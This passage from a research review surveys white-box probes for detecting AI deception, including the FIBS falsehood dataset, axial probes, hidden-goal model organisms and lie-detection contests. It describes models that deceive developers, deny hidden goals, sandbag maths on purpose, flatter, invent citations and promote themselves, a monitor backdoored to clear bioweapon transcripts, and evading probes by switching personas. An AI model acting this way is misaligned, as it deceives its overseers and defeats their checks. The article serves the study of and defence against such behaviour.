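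FAR.AI had argued for this kind of work in March in a position paper, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), which its Deception Team signed without individual names. The team mainly fears that a misaligned model will pass safety tests by deceiving its developers, then do harm once deployed. The leading safeguard is black-box monitoring, in which a second model reads what the first one writes. To show how this can fail, the team trained a model that always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions and denied having any such goal, so a monitor that read only the denial would have no evidence of the goal. Another of the team's models was an accurate safety monitor, except that it always declared a transcript safe if it showed the model itself helping with bioweapons.

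White-box methods use the model's activations instead. The team argued that a model needs to keep track of the truth to deceive consistently, and that a simple probe cannot collude because it has no goals. They also thought ordinary reinforcement learning was unlikely to teach a model to evade probes, because suppressing internal representations tends to damage a model's abilities. But they conceded that a probe can learn the wrong feature and fail on new kinds of data, and called for much larger and more varied datasets.

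### Knowing falsehoods

Deception usually implies an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish in a language model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe other explanations for answers that look deceptive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may be playing a role. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim.

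Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model itself believes are false. An honest mistake doesn't count, and neither does a misleading statement that is literally true. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- **Context.** The transcript clearly establishes the fact, for example in the result of a tool that the model used.
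- **Neutral questioning.** The model contradicts the fact under pressure, but states it when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- **Training.** The model did well on training data that it could not have predicted well without learning the fact.

A falsehood that contradicts clear evidence in the transcript is "contextual", and anyone who reads the transcript can spot it. Any other knowing falsehood is "introspective", because recognising it takes some knowledge of the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, since the same label holds for every model. The study therefore trained probes mainly on contextual falsehoods and tested whether they also worked on introspective ones.

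Smith and colleagues had already considered this change of target. They accepted that examples would be easier to find and that a good falsehood detector would also help catch deception. But they expected reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs to cause similar problems, since all three make it unclear what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their approach avoids "many, but not all" of these problems.

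### The dataset and the probes

The FIBS dataset (short for Falsehoods in Broad Settings) has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own source or method. Exactly half end in a falsehood. About three-quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to a conversation from an existing dataset. The original answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or dishonest. The same "Yes" is true in some transcripts and false in others, so a probe cannot detect lies from the wording alone. Most of the other transcripts come from models that played social deception games, answered under pressure to lie or spoke as a disreputable character.

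Four inexpensive language models checked the candidate transcripts, and the researchers kept a transcript only if all four agreed with its label. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on the judgement of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. The estimate doesn't count any errors that Fable shares with the labels, and it doesn't show whether a model in a fictional scenario is lying or acting. One family of transcripts comes from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a role and a motive to lie, and Smith and colleagues had found signs that Gemini treated MASK scenarios as fiction.

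The researchers compared four types of probe, all reading the same six layers. The simplest is a set of linear probes, one per layer, whose scores they average. Each works like the wall probes in the maze study and reads a single token. The most complex is the axial probe, which is itself a small transformer:

1. It compresses the activations at each of the six layers, for every token in the last question and answer, to 256 numbers.
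2. It combines information across tokens, then across layers, and repeats this four times.
3. It turns the result into a single score.

For Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest models in the study, the linear set has 24,582 adjustable numbers and the axial probe has about 7.3 million. In most tests, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the transcript twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No". Taking the difference between the two scores cancels out any tendency of the probe to score a whole conversation as suspicious.

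They report most results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on how common lies are or on the score threshold for flagging a lie.

### Changed quiz answers and political questions

To create lies about quiz answers, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts. They then added a note identifying one option as correct according to the answer key. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, always chose C on a question about the Paleolithic. When the note pointed to D, it argued for D without mentioning the key in its visible answer. The researchers then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "Yes" as its reply.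 The reply was false in this case, but true when the note pointed to C.

In the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and a much simpler measure, the "self-report", both had AUROCs close to 100%. The self-report compares the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No". The probe did better than the self-report on the smallest Qwen model and on two of the three Nemotron models.

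The follow-up question partly addresses the worry about changed beliefs, because it concerns the note's influence, not the Paleolithic. But a model may lack information about what influenced it.

The political test used 90 questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the answers. All four types of probe reached at least 98% on every model except the smallest. The self-report never passed 96% on the Qwen models, so the probes had a clearer advantage here. The researchers used only answers that the judge rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost entirely truthful, which excluded 81–92% of each model's answers. The probes would probably do worse on the ambiguous ones. The judge assessed whether an answer was false, which is only indirect evidence that the tested model believed it was false.

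### Models with hidden goals

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can test detection methods on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight, all versions of Qwen3.6-27B that pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. Seven came from the UK AI Security Institute, where Cooney, Africa and Irving had described them in *Did you lie?* (2026). Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs.

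They asked each organism about its own goal and the others' goals. An organism was lying if it denied having its own goal but honest if it denied having another's, so the same sentence could be a lie from one organism and true from another. They removed the organisms' written reasoning, which often stated the goal outright. They trained a separate axial probe for each organism on FIBS, not on the organism's hidden-goal lies.

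| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by the probe at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 99.7% | 99% | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 85% | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 91% | 86% | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 90% | 91% | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 96% | 25% |
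| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 97% | 48% |
| Gets maths wrong on purpose in English | 63% | 72% | 5% |
| Median | 90.8% | 91.3% | 40% |

On five of the eight organisms, the axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. This is good evidence that something learned from contextual falsehoods carries over to lies that a reader could not spot. But the self-report did about as well overall without any training data, and each method beat the other on four organisms. The axial probe's extra complexity hardly helped, since the linear probes had a median of 90%.

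The two organisms with a belief about the user's gender show that the probe can miss information present in the model. The self-report reached 96–97% on them. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 98–99%.

For the maths organism, Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when the transcript contains no example of it underperforming. When they first had it answer a maths question badly, the AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. They had counted a denial as a lie only if the organism's reasoning showed the hidden goal, so in some sense the goal was already present. They also suggest that the wording of this reasoning may confuse the probe, since the organism tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform rather than that it underperforms.

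### A lie under only one persona

The Bird Labs organism has two personas. When told in its instructions that the user is an enterprise customer, it promotes Bird Labs and denies doing so. When told that the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. The probe's AUROC was 99.7% for enterprise users but 75% for free users, where the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

The low figure may be correct, because the free-tier persona has no hidden goal and its denial may be sincere. But an auditor who talks only to that persona would find nothing wrong. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a model could also evade detection by switching to a persona that doesn't know the truth, which would deceive people without any persona lying.

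Personas with false beliefs pose a different problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of eight earlier probes failed to flag falsehoods from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes tracked other things, such as whether an answer followed instructions or how likely the model was to give it. These researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model's default assistant persona believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues define belief relative to the current context, so it is less clear whether their probes should flag a model playing a flat-earther.

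### False alarms when lies are rare

Even the result on enterprise users would produce many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose that a probe catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, and that 1 denial in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 denials:

- 100 are lies, and the probe flags 94 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the probe flags 198 of them.

Only 94 of the 292 flags, or 32%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of denials are lies, and the probe catches a share *r* of lies and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest denials, the share of correct flags is:

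*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1 denial in 10 were a lie, 84% of the probe's flags would be right, but that assumes the probe catches 94% of lies, as it did for the best organism. At the median catch rate of 40%, with 1 lie in 100 denials, only about one flag in six would be right, and the probe would miss most of the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice. A flag is a reason to investigate a model but does not prove that it lied.

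### Disagreements about lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues had got much worse results from their own detectors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, for which chance is 50%. For the three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning, the medians fell from 81–85% on models told to lie to 50–65% on models trained to lie. They concluded that current detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other auditing tools. They also suggested trying probes that read several layers, as the axial probe does.

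In reply, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the axial probe with the best probe from that study. On the seven shared organisms, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 94%, against 75% for the older probe. Their own single-layer linear probes reached medians of 74–86%, which suggests that the probe's design accounts for about half the gap or more, depending on the layer. They did not separate the effects of other differences, such as the training data and the choice of honest answers. In this comparison, the axial probe also had access to the organisms' reasoning, but it still did slightly worse than the older probe on the maths organism. Cooney and colleagues had not trained their organisms to evade detectors, so neither study shows how well probes would work on a model that had learned to evade them.

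Berger (2026) argues in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that the focus on falsehoods is too narrow. He found that some models could reliably mislead without saying anything false, and that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected this less well than they detected lies. Follow-up questions partly address this problem. If a model has misled someone and then says "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful, the second statement may be a lie even if the first was not. Some FIBS transcripts have this form. This approach works only if the model recognises that its earlier answer was misleading.

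EleutherAI, an AI research group, has the opposite complaint. It thinks that defining a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false is too broad. By that definition, sarcasm is a lie, and so is a model's answer that announces it is about to be deceptive and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

In July 2026, EleutherAI competed in *Aletheia's Quest*, a lie-detection contest run by Cadenza Labs that ranked detectors with and without access to a model's internals separately. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, its text-only detector reached an average AUROC of 92.6% on the public leaderboard, and adding internal signals raised this only to 94.5%. A rival team overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with about 95% for text alone and 97% with internals. When EleutherAI later tested five linear probes on a wider range of data, each scored honest answers as more deceptive than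 lies on at least one dataset.

These results seriously challenge the claim that detectors need access to a model's internals, but they depend on the kind of lie. Most of the contest's lies seem to have concerned facts about the world, which the judging model could check against its own knowledge. In one of EleutherAI's experiments, every reply was "I don't know", and judges still picked out the false ones with an AUROC of 66–76%, apparently by guessing what the other model would know. A text-only monitor might do well on the quiz test in the FIBS study for the same reason. But it could not use its own knowledge to identify a hidden goal, and EleutherAI doubts that anyone can solve lie detection robustly without looking inside the model.

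Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on AI agents, where the best ones caught more harmful actions than text monitors that could not see the agents' reasoning, at a fraction of the cost. They "strongly recommend" that developers use white-box probes to monitor any deployment of potentially risky models, such as those with strong hacking abilities. The agent results support this recommendation better than the hidden-goal results do. Monitoring happens while a model acts, when any harmful persona is likely to be active, whereas an audit before deployment might never bring that persona out. The researchers say progress on audits depends on a better understanding of personas.
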